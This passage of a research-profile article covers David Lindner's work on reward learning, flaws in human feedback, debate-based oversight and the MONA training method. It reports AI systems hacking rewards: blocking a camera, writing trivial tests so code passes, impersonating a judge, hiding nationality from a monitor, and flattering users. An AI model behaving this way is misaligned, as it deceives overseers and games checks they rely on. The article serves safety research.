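# David Lindner on reward learning, the limits of human feedback and myopic optimization

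## Active reward learning: which questions to ask a person

David Lindner is a research scientist on Google DeepMind's AGI Safety and Alignment team. He studied physics in Cologne and data science at ETH Zurich, according to AMLD's profile *David Lindner*, and received his doctorate from ETH in 2023 under Andreas Krause and Katja Hofmann. His recent work, according to MATS's profile *David Lindner*, deals with AI systems that deceive their developers, and includes MONA, a training method meant to stop systems from learning multi-step ways of cheating their reward. His earlier doctoral work was narrower. He studied which questions a machine should ask people to learn what they want when their time is limited.

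Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a system by trial and error. The system acts, receives a number after each step, and adjusts its behaviour so as to collect more. The rule that produces the numbers is the reward function. The system's own rule for choosing an action in each situation is its policy, and the total reward over a whole task is the return. Researchers usually count later rewards a little less, so the expected return of a policy $\pi$ is

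$$G(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots\right]$$

with $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. Training searches for a policy with a high $G$.

Unlike chess and video games, most tasks do not come with a score. In his thesis, *Algorithmic Foundations for Safe and Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lindner (2023) uses driving as an example. A reward function for driving has to capture how a human driver weighs safety, comfort and speed, while also giving the system something to learn from at most steps. He cites a survey of the driving literature by Knox and colleagues, who found that many published reward functions fail basic consistency checks. Some omit important attributes, and some leave loopholes that a system can exploit.

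Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) gets around the problem by learning the reward function from people's judgements. Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, set out the standard recipe for language models. People see two responses to the same prompt and say which is better. Developers then fit a reward model, an estimate of the reward function, on the assumption that

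$$P(\text{first preferred to second}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_1-r_2)}}$$

where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the rewards of the two responses. Equal rewards make the judgement a coin toss, a gap of one unit makes it 73% likely that the person picks the better response, and a gap of two units makes it 88%. The fitted model is the one that makes the recorded judgements most probable. Finally, RL trains the language model to score well on the reward model, with a penalty for drifting far from where it started.

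Lindner explained why he worked on this in *David Lindner*, a statement he wrote at ETH for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology. He held that much of the existential risk from AI comes from the difficulty of specifying what a very capable system should pursue. Learning from people is a way to address this, but only if it scales and stays competitive, so it has to work with few questions. A developer who finds human judgements too expensive can always go back to a hand-written score. Lindner does not state this economic reason, but the word "competitive" makes little sense without it.

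### Information Directed Reward Learning

In active reward learning, the system chooses which questions to ask. Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues (2021), in *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning*, argued that asking wherever the reward model is least certain wastes questions, because an accurate reward model is only a means to a good policy. In their example, a robot fetches food for a person whose tastes it does not know. It can take only four steps, and only two routes could turn out to be the best. Both routes pass the cherry and neither reaches the pear, so the person's opinion of cherries and pears cannot affect the choice. The robot needs to ask only about the apple and the corn, which takes two questions instead of four.

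Their method, IDRL, turns this into a loop.

1. Keep a probability distribution over reward functions. The main version uses a Gaussian process, a model in which the rewards of any set of states have a joint normal distribution, so that an answer about one state also shifts the estimate for similar states.
2. Draw a reward function at random from this belief and find the best policy for it. Repeat, typically five times. This procedure, Thompson sampling, produces policies roughly in proportion to the probability that each is the best one.
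3. Among these candidates, pick the pair $\pi_1, \pi_2$ whose difference in return, $\Delta = G(\pi_1) - G(\pi_2)$, is most uncertain.
4. Ask the question that should reveal most about $\Delta$, update the belief with the answer, and go round again.

"Reveal most" has an exact meaning. Write $D$ for the answers so far, $q$ for a possible question, $y$ for its answer, and $H$ for entropy, a measure of how spread out a belief is. The information gain of the question is the entropy it is expected to remove:

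$$I(\Delta; (q,y) \mid D) = H(\Delta \mid D) - H(\Delta \mid D \cup \{(q,y)\})$$

For normally distributed beliefs, this reduces to $\tfrac{1}{2}\ln(\text{variance before}/\text{variance after})$, and the system can calculate the later variance before anyone has answered. The variance of $\Delta$ depends only on states that the two policies visit with different frequency, so the cherry does not affect it. Lindner and his coauthors considered asking directly which policy is optimal, but rejected the idea because it would require a distribution over all possible policies and would use questions to separate policies that are about equally good.

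An invented example shows how this differs from asking about whatever is most uncertain. Suppose three plans have independent normal beliefs about their value. A has mean 10 and standard deviation 1, B has mean 9.5 and standard deviation 1, and C has mean 0 and standard deviation 3. C is by far the most uncertain, but the difference between C and A has mean −10 and standard deviation $\sqrt{3^2+1^2} \approx 3.16$, so C beats A with probability below 0.1%. B beats A with probability of about 36%, so the useful question is about A and B. Suppose also that answers have noise with standard deviation 1. A question about C then removes much of the uncertainty about C but none about A versus B. Asking for the value of B cuts the variance of the A–B difference from 2 to 1.5, an information gain of 0.14 nats. Asking the person to compare A and B directly cuts it to 0.67, a gain of 0.55 nats.

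Step 3 on its own would get this example wrong. The difference between A and C has variance 10, against 2 for A and B, so a search for the most uncertain pair among all three plans would choose a pair that includes C. Thompson sampling keeps C out of the candidates because five draws include it with probability below 0.4%. The method depends heavily on good candidates, and producing them takes most of its computation.

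Lindner and his co-authors tested IDRL in simulation, with a program answering the questions from a hidden "true" reward function. The environments ranged from 10×10 grids with walls and objects, through a driving simulator, to robots in the physics simulator MuJoCo. There were five rival rules:

- choosing questions at random
- maximising information about the reward itself
- looking for the highest reward (expected improvement)
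- picking the question that would change the current policy most
- comparing policies that each do badly under the other's reward function

Not every competing method suited every task. The clearest result came from a task in which a simulated robot had to move forward along a corridor and stop at a goal, and the method could ask 20 questions. Regret is the return lost compared with a policy trained on the true reward.

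| Rule for choosing questions | Regret, swimming robot | Regret, four-legged robot |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 11.8 | 15 |
| Information about the reward | 13.3 | 17.2 |
| Expected improvement | 12.0 | 17.5 |
| IDRL, candidates updated 20 times | 2.4 | 2.2 |
| IDRL, candidates updated once | 7.6 | 12 |

IDRL's advantage was smaller in other experiments. In the driving simulator, it only slightly outperformed the rule that seeks information about the reward. A neural-network version, given 1,400 comparisons on each of eight standard MuJoCo tasks, learned faster on average but did worse than asking random questions on a few tasks, including HalfCheetah, the task on which the authors had tuned their settings.

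On the swimming corridor, IDRL ran for about 40 hours against two or three for its rivals, because it kept training extra policies to decide what to ask. Eberhard, Metni and colleagues, who wanted to use RL to design molecules and reduce drag on airfoils, objected in *Actively Learning Costly Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) that this does not scale to tasks where agents take a lot of computation to train. Lindner's group had already acknowledged this and recommended the method where answers are harder to get than computing time. They also acknowledged that IDRL learns the reward only where it bears on the present choice, and that in the small environments its reward model was usually less accurate overall than its rivals' models. This limitation matters more for safety, because the neglected parts of the reward may be the ones that count in a new environment.

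### Learning from behaviour, and learning limits

Inverse RL starts from an expert's behaviour and looks for a reward function that makes this behaviour optimal. In *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Lindner, Krause and Ramponi (2022) studied a system that also does not know its environment and must reach a place before it can see what the expert would do there. A person might prefer a treasure to a carrot and still recommend the path to the carrot, because the treasure is very hard to reach. A system that knows nothing about the paths cannot tell whether the person prefers the carrot. Their algorithm, AceIRL, explores where more knowledge of the environment or the expert could still change which policy looks best. The paper assumes finitely many states and actions, tasks of fixed length, and an expert who acts optimally. Since many reward functions fit the same behaviour,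 AceIRL aims to recover the whole set that fits. They prove that it does so to accuracy $\epsilon$, with high probability, from a number of samples of order at most $H^5 R_{\max}^2 SA/\epsilon^2$, ignoring logarithmic factors, where $H$ is the length of the task, $R_{\max}$ the largest reward, and $S$ and $A$ the numbers of states and actions. Their bound is the same for uniform sampling by a system that can jump to any state. A second bound for AceIRL is tighter when the best action is clearly better than the next best. The matching bounds are worst-case guarantees, and in practice the methods that had to explore needed many more samples. On a test with four paths, AceIRL needed about 10,800 samples and random exploration about 17,800, while the methods that could jump needed fewer than 2,000. On a small gridworld, AceIRL did no better than random exploration.

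Some of what people want is a limit, which shouldn't be traded off against speed or profit. In *Interactively Learning Preference Constraints in Linear Bandits*, Lindner, Tschiatschek and colleagues (2022) treat such limits as constraints, separate from the reward. They assume a finite list of options, a known reward, and one unknown constraint, with both the reward and the constraint linear in the options' features. The system may try forbidden options while learning, as in a simulator, but its final choice must be permitted. For example, a cookie manufacturer can calculate calories from a recipe but needs customer trials to find out whether 95% of people like the result. Their algorithm, ACOL, asks only about options that might be permitted and that would beat the best option already known to be permitted. They prove a lower bound on the number of questions any method needs, which grows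 as options get closer to the boundary of what the constraint allows, and show that ACOL matches it in the worst case up to logarithmic factors. They also tested what happens in a driving simulation when three vehicles block the road. A car that had learned good driving as a penalty within its reward tried to squeeze through, while a car with the same preferences as a constraint stopped. Unlike the constraint, the penalty needed retuning for each new scenario. ACOL needed around 100,000 answers in that simulation, and around 1,000 when the proven margins of error were replaced with tuned ones that carry no guarantee.

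### If the answers are wrong

All three papers assume that the person is right apart from noise. In IDRL and ACOL, an answer is the true value plus a random error that averages out to zero. AceIRL makes a stronger assumption, that the expert's policy is optimal. Under these assumptions, repetition can reduce the error as far as needed, and the only question is how much repetition is practical.

If, in the invented example, plan A is really better than B by 0.5 but the person consistently overrates B by 1, perhaps because its results look tidier, comparisons will put B ahead by 0.5 on average. After twenty comparisons, the system estimates A's advantage at about −0.48, with a standard deviation of 0.22, and gives A less than a 2% chance of being the better plan. More questions make it more confident in this wrong answer. Careful selection can make the problem worse, because the system concentrates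 on close contenders, where a small consistent error is enough to reverse the order. The experiments in the three papers could not have revealed this problem, because they all used a program in place of a person. In his thesis, Lindner separated such human factors from the algorithmic questions he was pursuing. The efficiency results therefore support the claim that a system can manage with far fewer answers if people's answers are sound on average.

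### Choosing questions for language models

Since these experiments, language models have replaced the simulated robots. A question is now usually a prompt with two candidate responses, and the answers number in the tens of thousands. Much of the data collection is not active. Melikidze and colleagues say that the preference data for open models such as Tulu 3 and Olmo 2 came from applying one fixed selection rule to every prompt. For Olmo 3, the developers paired a large model's response with a small model's and treated the large model's as better, without asking a judge.

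Melikidze's group, which includes Krause but not Lindner, compared rules for choosing which pair of responses to have judged for each prompt. Thirty open models supplied the candidate responses, and a reward model estimated the quality of each one and the uncertainty of that estimate. The group then trained an eight-billion-parameter model on the judged pairs using DPO, which trains without a separate reward model. Picking the most uncertain pair raised the average score on four benchmarks by 0.016, compared with 0.046 for random pairs. A rule that draws two plausibly best responses by Thompson sampling, a close relative of IDRL's candidate step, raised it by 0.023. The two best active rules, which chose pairs with a large expected gap in quality, raised it by 0.120 and 0.127. Models trained on 5,000 to 10,000 such pairs outperformed models trained on 60,000 random ones.

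IDRL's principle of choosing questions to improve the final policy has held up better than its specific method. Choosing questions this way does beat choosing them to reduce uncertainty, but the best question depends on how the developer will use the answer. DPO trains directly on the judged pairs, and the model learns little about what to avoid from two strong answers. When the group trained a reward model instead, the most uncertain pairs did about as well as random ones, which did well.

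Theory has advanced in the same years. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) gives what its authors believe is the first guarantee for active preference learning that adapts to how hard the particular problem is, where earlier work covered the worst case. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, also considers which annotator to ask, since some people are more reliable than others on a given subject. It warns that nobody has fully studied how good the usual approximations are when the reward model is a deep network. Many methods with proven guarantees also need a person available at every round of training, which *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls impractical.

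This research still rarely involves real people. Melikidze and colleagues used a large language model as the judge to keep their comparisons affordable and repeatable. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) reports faster learning from a small number of questions, but leaves a full training run with human raters to future work.

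## Why human feedback can mislead a system trained on it

### Noise and bias in the standard model of choice

A system that learns from people sees only their choices, so it needs an assumption about how those choices relate to what people value. The usual assumption is the Boltzmann model. If options A and B have rewards $r_A$ and $r_B$, a person prefers A with probability

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{\beta r_A}}{e^{\beta r_A}+e^{\beta r_B}}$$

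where $\beta$ measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At $\beta = 0$ every choice is a coin toss, and at very high $\beta$ the person almost never errs. With $\beta = 1$ this is the formula in the RLHF recipe above. Reward learning runs it backwards. If people choose A 73% of the time, the learned gap is $\ln(0.73/0.27) \approx 1$.

Errors that favour neither side do limited damage. Suppose A is better by 1, but on a fifth of the comparisons the raters are tired and answer at random. A now wins 68% of the time, and the learned gap shrinks from 1 to 0.78, so A still ranks ahead. Now suppose the raters are alert, but B agrees with something they already believe, and they rate it 1.5 units higher for that. A then wins only 38% of the time, and the learned gap is −0.5. As in the earlier example of the two plans, collecting more answers with the same bias does not help. *Rater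 State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that when shared working conditions push distressed annotators' errors in one direction, those errors can survive averaging over a large data set.

Training can then enlarge the bias. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) studied sycophancy, a model's tendency to endorse what the user believes even when it is false. RLHF trades off high reward against drift from the starting model. Under the optimal trade-off, the probability of each response is proportional to its starting probability times $e^{kr}$, where $r$ is its learned reward and $k$ is the strength of optimization. With two possible responses, the odds of the higher-reward one grow by a factor of $e^{k \cdot \text{gap}}$, where the gap is the difference between their rewards. If a model initially agreed with a false belief 30% of the time, a gap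 of 0.5 in favour of agreeing and $k = 4$ would make it agree 76% of the time after training.

To see how often real reward models have such a gap, they took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, then scored them all with public reward models. On 30–40% of the prompts, the agreeing responses had the higher average reward. Choosing the best-scoring of several responses made sycophancy more common on those prompts and less common on the others, as the theory predicts.

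### What the Boltzmann model leaves out

In *Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions* (2022), Lindner and Mennatallah El-Assady, then a colleague at ETH, argued that RL researchers were relying on plainly wrong assumptions about people. They wanted models of feedback to be personal, contextual and dynamic. Their criticism also applies to Lindner's own algorithms of the time, which assumed unbiased answers or an optimal expert.

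Feedback is personal because character and prior knowledge affect it. An expert may be able to demonstrate a task almost perfectly, and a novice who can't may still judge it well with a suitable interface. Feedback also depends on context. A doctor might check an AI system's information more carefully than someone using a phone assistant would. And feedback changes over time, as people get tired or learn how the system behaves. A single fixed $\beta$ can't represent these differences.

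A rater's choices alone do not distinguish a bias from a preference. In the example above, a 38% win rate for A fits both a biased rater for whom A is better and an unbiased rater for whom B is better by 0.5. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (2022) concludes that if the choice model cannot explain behaviour when the reward is known, nobody can use it to infer the correct reward from behaviour. The learner needs outside knowledge of how people err, and Lindner and El-Assady looked for it in psychology, neuroscience and other fields. Their paper lists 18 research questions but contains no algorithm or experiment. They also conceded that realistic models would probably make RL harder, since simple models are used mainly because they are tractable.

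Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, had a language model look for signs of cognitive bias in each comparison and adjusted $\beta$ accordingly. A comparison with a low $\beta$ changes the learned reward less. They report more rational models even from strongly biased data. But the method can only give suspect answers less weight, so if every answer to a question is biased the same way, the learned ranking stays wrong. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) points out two further limits, which are inherent in pairwise data. People sometimes prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, which no set of rewards can reproduce, and pairwise choices cannot reveal which kinds of annotator produced them. Identifying those kinds would require people to rank three or more responses.

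### The 2023 survey

*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023) collects the known problems with RLHF, which had become the main method for finetuning chatbots. Lindner is one of 32 authors. The contribution statement names Casper and Davies as the central writers and lists Lindner among 25 people who helped with writing and planning, so it doesn't show whether any particular argument is his.

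The survey sorts most problems by the stage at which they arise. It also separates "tractable" problems, which better RLHF could solve, from "fundamental" ones, which would require a method other than RLHF. The table gives one example of each type for every stage.

| Stage | Tractable | Fundamental |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback | Evaluators lack information about what happened | Evaluators cannot judge difficult work well |
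| Reward model | Testing a reward model is expensive | One reward function stands for people who disagree |
| Policy | RL makes outputs less varied | Correct rewards can still teach the wrong goal |

The tractable feedback problem is that evaluators may see less than the policy can observe. In one case, people judged flat images of a robotic hand as it learned to grasp an object. The hand learned to move into their line of sight to the object, because on the screen this looked the same as reaching for it. The remedy is to show evaluators everything the policy can observe. This does not help with the fundamental problem, which is that people overlook errors in what they are shown. In an experiment the survey cites, people with unlimited time to check model-written summaries missed over half of the critical errors. When evaluators miss errors, training favours whatever wins their approval,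 such as a confident tone.

The survey reports that evaluators in three large projects agreed with each other, or with the researchers, only 63–77% of the time. Standard methods for fitting a reward model treat this disagreement as noise. If 70% of people want blunt answers and 30% want gentle ones, the Boltzmann fit gives blunt answers a reward advantage of $\ln(7/3) \approx 0.85$, as if everyone mildly preferred them. With $k = 4$ again, a model that started out blunt half the time would become blunt 97% of the time. The survey acknowledges that this is a problem for AI alignment in general and is not specific to RLHF.

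A policy can learn the wrong goal even with perfect feedback. If two goals always coincide during training, correct rewards cannot show which one the policy has learned, and the goals may no longer coincide once the policy is in use. In one scenario in the survey, a system learns to pursue the mechanism that gives out the reward.

The authors call the distinction between tractable and fundamental problems soft, and it depends partly on what counts as RLHF. They list evaluators' limited ability as a fundamental problem, yet they also list AI help for evaluators as a way to improve human feedback. Lindner next worked on a version of this approach.

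### Weak judges for strong systems

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising systems that may outperform their supervisors at the task in hand. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, had found that people chatting with an unreliable model did better than the model alone and better than they did unaided. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, an eleven-author Google DeepMind paper that includes Lindner, put weaker language models in the place of the people. Each question had two possible answers, and they compared three main protocols:

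- debate, in which two copies of a strong model argue for opposite answers and the judge decides
- consultancy, in which one strong model argues for an assigned answer, wrong half the time, and the judge asks it questions
- direct answering, in which the judge gets no help

Consultancy simulates a worst case of RLHF, where people cannot tell good answers from bad. The experiments covered nine tasks with 128 questions each and took about five million model calls. In three reading tasks, only the debaters and consultants could see the article. Everyone had the same information in the other six tasks, five of which covered mathematics, logic and general or scientific knowledge, while the sixth used images. Gemini Pro 1.5 served as the debaters and consultants. The judges were Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro 1.0 and Gemini Pro 1.5 itself.

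Debate led to more accurate judgements than consultancy on every type of task, though consultancy was easy to beat given how often the consultant was wrong. Compared with direct answering, debate helped every judge but the weakest on the reading tasks, though a judge who read the article did better still. On the five text tasks without hidden information, debate helped GPT-3.5 ($p = 0.037$), made no significant difference to Gemini Pro 1.0 ($p = 0.1$), and made Gemma 7B and Gemini Pro 1.5 less accurate. It made no significant difference on the image task ($p = 0.11$).

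Debate gave more encouraging results when the strong model could choose which answer to defend. A lone consultant persuaded the judge about equally often whether its choice was right or wrong. In a debate, the judge caught many more of the wrong choices but was slightly less accurate on the right ones. This matters for training because rewarding a wrong answer reinforces it. However, the experiments involved no training, and good arguments did not always persuade the judge. The team examined 12 mistakes by its strongest judge on the logic task and found that 11 came from the judge's own faulty reasoning, often after the losing debater had correctly identified the flaw.

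Two years later, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) ran the training experiment, without Lindner. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, they trained a model on mathematics problems with a weaker model's verdict as the reward. Without debate, the reward rose while accuracy fell, because the model learned to insert text that impersonated the judge. By 30% of the way through training, it did so in about 90% of its answers. Adding a critic, trained to argue against each solution, kept the judge reliable for much longer. Peak accuracy was 74.7% with debate, 72.6% without it and 77.3% when a program checked the answers, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. The stability matters more than the two-point gain in peak accuracy, since a developer without an answer key would not know when to stop training. That stability required a word limit on the critic, which otherwise won almost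 every debate by writing at length.

Other results from 2026 narrow down when debate helps. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, found a benefit for three of five pairs of models on code and logic puzzles. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of repeating them. Judges then accepted wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested people on unfamiliar scientific and technological topics, with participants chosen so that about half began with a false belief. Debate raised their accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, where guessing would score 50%, while consultancy made no significant difference. Results with AI judges were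 mixed. GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 dropped from 85% to 79%, though that drop fell just short of statistical significance.

### Rewards that a program checks

For some tasks, developers now replace the human judge with a program that checks each answer and returns the reward, a method called RL with verifiable rewards. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) credits this method with driving the recent progress of reasoning models. Fatigue and flattery don't affect a unit test. Shapira and colleagues observe that if its reward favours bad answers, this is best understood as a mistake in the specification, whereas a biased reward model may accurately record what people prefer.

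The checker can still be wrong. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) reports an audit of 1,860 tasks for AI agents that found exploitable checkers in 22% of them, including 47 of the 89 environments in the widely used benchmark Terminal Bench 2.0. The auditors had told the models to look for exploits, so models in ordinary training may find fewer. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* describes experiments that trained small models with deliberately flawed checkers. Training with one overly lenient checker lowered true performance in every replication, significantly in most.

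Many tasks have no such checker. Elasky and colleagues note that creative writing and the design of experiments still depend heavily on human labels or ratings by other models. The limits of human judgement that the survey describes therefore matter much less than they did in mathematics and programming, but they still matter as much in other areas.

### Whether RLHF works well enough

There is a good practical case for RLHF because it lets people teach what they can recognise but could not write down or demonstrate. Even Casper and colleagues call it key to developing state-of-the-art language models. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), the Boltzmann model has been useful despite its faults. RLHF can also discourage sycophancy. On most of the prompts that Shapira's group tested, the reward models favoured correcting the user, and optimizing against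 them made the answers more truthful.

Developers can also repair their mistakes. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT, that flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened its primary reward signal, according to its explanation in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*. Users complained, and OpenAI started to withdraw the update on 28 April, as it recounts in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

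*The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that OpenAI's offline tests missed the problem and that some testers found the model slightly off, but the company launched the update because users in trials rated it well. Human approval was both the training signal and the check on the training, an arrangement in which the 2023 survey had warned that the two fail together.

Users could see the flattery in GPT-4o's update, but evaluators can miss other errors. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) found, in 150 hours of human study, that ordinary RLHF can make models better at convincing people of wrong answers. People who are convinced do not complain, so the quick withdrawal of GPT-4o's update is weak evidence that developers would catch these errors.

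## How MONA works and what its experiments found

Developers usually deal with reward hacking by spotting it and correcting the reward, which fails when evaluators can't see that anything is wrong. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) proposed a training method for this situation, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. Training stops rewarding long plans unless the overseer, meaning the person, group or model whose judgement supplies the reward, could see in advance why each step was a good idea. The overseer does not have to recognise bad behaviour.

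Seven people at Google DeepMind wrote the paper. Rohin Shah and Sebastian Farquhar set the project's goals, and Farquhar led the team and wrote most of the text. Lindner led the work on the formalism, theory and algorithmic implementation. He was also responsible for the coding experiment, which built on a pilot by David Elson and Ian Goodfellow. He managed Caleb Biddulph, who designed and ran the gridworld experiments. Vikrant Varma was responsible for the experiment on loan applications.

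### Single-step and multi-step reward hacking

Reward hacking means getting a high reward in a way the designer would not want if they understood it. In single-step reward hacking, one undesired action earns a high reward by itself, as when a flattering response immediately gets a good rating. In multi-step reward hacking, a policy earns a high return through an undesired strategy that needs at least two steps, none of which is enough alone. For example, an agent might first block a camera and later do something that the camera would have stopped. A step ends when the agent receives a reward or a response from its environment that it could react to.

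Multi-step hacks can be much harder to detect. Early steps can interfere with the evaluation of later ones, for example by blocking a camera, or lead to situations no person has seen before. When DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played the champion Lee Sedol, its 37th move in the second game looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. The rules of Go determine who wins, so a baffling move that leads to a high reward must be a good one. But when the reward is only roughly right, a baffling strategy may earn a high reward by exploiting a flaw in it, and the overseer may be unable to tell.

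MONA does not address single-step hacks. It is progress only if single actions are easier to evaluate than long sequences and single-step hacks are usually less dangerous, two assumptions that Farquhar, Lindner and Shah state in the blog post *MONA*. Both depend on the size of a step, which the developer can choose. If one step consisted of writing and launching a large program, judging it could be as hard as judging a long plan.

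### Where the agent's foresight comes from

Ordinary RL picks actions for their expected return, and this is what makes the agent plan. An action that earns nothing now gets credit for the rewards it makes possible later, whether or not anybody understands the connection. MONA leaves the later rewards out. In a state $s_t$, it chooses the action $a$ that maximizes

$$r_I(s_t,a) + r_A(s_t,a)$$

where $r_I$ is the immediate reward and $r_A$ is the approval, the overseer's forecast of how useful the action will be for the rest of the task. The optimization is myopic because it looks only one step ahead. The approval is not, so the agent can still learn to do things that pay off much later, provided the overseer expects them to.

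MONA requires only a small change to a standard training program. The agent attempts the task, and the program records each action and its reward. The program then splits the recording into single-step episodes, so that no later reward counts toward an earlier action. It adds the overseer's approval to each step's reward, if the reward does not already include it, and runs the normal update.

The paper also proves a lower bound on how well such an agent performs if the forecasts are exact. Suppose the approval for an action equals the return that an expert would collect from the resulting state. In every state, MONA then picks the action that would be best if the expert took over afterwards. By a standard result in RL, the resulting policy earns at least as much as the expert from any starting point. An agent that only imitated the expert would match the expert's return but couldn't exceed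 it.

### The incentive theorem

A short proof of the central safety claim uses a causal influence diagram, a graph in which arrows show what affects what. An agent has a control incentive on a quantity if it could score higher by controlling that quantity directly. This is true exactly when the diagram has a path of arrows from the agent's decision, through the quantity, to something that counts toward the agent's objective.

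Under ordinary RL, an action affects the immediate state and, through it, every later state in the task. Each state produces a reward, and the objective includes all of these rewards, so the agent has a control incentive on every later state and reward. Under MONA, the objective for an action includes only that step's immediate reward and approval. The action still affects later states, but those states don't affect anything in the objective, so the agent has a control incentive only on the immediate state, the immediate reward and the approval.

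So an agent gains nothing under MONA by preparing a hack for later, even if it knows how to carry one out. It can still gain by misleading the overseer now, for example by making a useless action look promising. The theorem also assumes that the approval doesn't depend on what happens later. If it did, the diagram would have an arrow from the later states to the approval, and the incentive to prepare hacks would return.

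### Camera Dropbox

The simplest of the three test environments is a 4×4 grid with two boxes and a hole in one corner. The agent earns +1 for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 per step, with a limit of 50 steps. The designers want only one box in the hole. A camera monitors the hole and ends the task when it detects a box going in, but the agent can block the camera's view with one box and then push both into the hole.

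Suppose that pushing in one box takes 5 steps, and blocking the camera and pushing in both takes 15. The returns are

$$1 - 5(0.01) = 0.95 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 2 - 15(0.01) = 1.85$$

so ordinary RL learns to block the camera. For MONA, the team computed the approval from a policy that does the task as intended, under a scoring rule that gives +1 for the first box and −1 for any further one. In the invented example, a first step towards the hole costs 0.01 and leaves the intended policy four steps from finishing, so its total is $-0.01 + 0.96 = 0.95$. If a first step towards blocking the camera leaves the intended policy six steps from finishing, its total is $-0.01 + 0.94 = 0.93$. The agent heads for the hole. The second box never enters the comparison, because it is neither an immediate reward nor part of the forecast.

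The optimization horizon is the number of steps of future reward that count when training reinforces an action. MONA has a horizon of one step, while ordinary RL has a horizon as long as the task. In the invented example, if we ignore approval, an agent that looks fewer than 5 steps ahead sees no reward from the start and fails. From 5 to 14 steps, it sees one box and does the task as intended. From 15 steps, it sees both boxes and blocks the camera. The experiments showed the same three outcomes as the horizon grew. When the team added random errors to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do well, but even with large errors, some horizons gave strong performance without hacking. In a variant where the agent needed up to three boxes to block the camera, it could have a longer horizon without hacking when the hack was more complicated, but a developer would not know in advance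 how complicated the simplest hack is.

A longer horizon doesn't always bring a higher return. The paper includes a three-step problem where an agent that looks one step ahead gets a return of 91 and an agent that looks two steps ahead gets −91, because the plan that looks best over two steps ends badly. Adjusting the horizon is therefore only a rough way to trade off safety and performance.

An agent trained with MONA might avoid a hack because it never happens to try it, or because training doesn't reinforce it. To test which, the team started a neural-network agent from a policy that always blocked the camera. MONA removed this behaviour and taught the intended one in about as many steps as it had needed from scratch, which supports the second explanation. The gridworld provides less evidence about real overseers, since the approval came from a program that already knew the right solution.

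### Two experiments with language models

The other two environments used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small Google language model, on two-step tasks. Ordinary RL and MONA used the same rewards at each step and differed only in whether the reward for the second step also counted towards the first.

In the coding task, the agent read a programming problem in plain language and wrote ten tests for it, each pairing an input with the expected output. A fixed copy of the model graded the tests on validity and correctness, but not on how well they covered the problem. The agent then wrote the program, and its reward was the share of its own tests that the program passed, less a small penalty for length. The task stands in for work so hard to evaluate that people depend on the AI system to help define success. The team measured true performance with better tests for each problem, which it kept out of training.

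Over ten runs with different random seeds, the agent trained with ordinary RL scored high on the measured reward and low on the held-out tests. After about 500 training steps, it typically wrote the same trivial test ten times. For one sorting problem, every test used the already sorted list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, and the program returned its input unchanged. MONA's agent scored lower on the measured reward but much higher on the held-out tests, and its program for the same problem sorted the list. Both agents had tried easy tests during training, but only ordinary RL reinforced them.

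MONA removed the reward for writing easy tests but didn't add one for writing demanding tests, because the grader ignored coverage. The agent still wrote fairly varied tests because the model already tended to write reasonable ones. A model without that tendency would probably have needed an overseer who rewarded coverage.

The coding task also had a single-step hack, which MONA did not protect against. The agent could write a program that recognised each test input and returned the stored answer. Farquhar and colleagues report that this happened in some cases, but the penalty for length made it a poor strategy.

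In the loan task, the agent first summarized an application and then accepted or rejected it from the summary alone. A second model, the monitor, penalized any reference to the applicant's nationality in the summary. The team built the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while comparing income with expenses predicted it 70% of the time. A right decision earned +1 and a wrong one −1, so an agent that ignored nationality could average at most $0.7 - 0.3 = 0.4$.

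Across five seeds, ordinary RL exceeded that limit while the monitor found almost nothing to penalize. To check the cause, the team changed only the nationality on each application. The ordinary-RL agent's score fell sharply, so its decisions depended on nationality, and its summaries must have carried that information past the monitor. MONA's agent scored about 0.4, and changing the nationality made no difference to its score.

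The summary alone might have been enough for this hack, which would make it a single-step hack. To test this, the team gave the agent's summaries to a separate, untrained copy of the model and let it decide. Early in training, the copy did nearly as well as the ordinary-RL agent, so the hack needed little coordination between the two steps. Later, the agent did considerably better than the copy from the same summaries, which means the two steps had adapted to each other. By the paper's definition, the hack became multi-step only during training.

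### What approval may depend on

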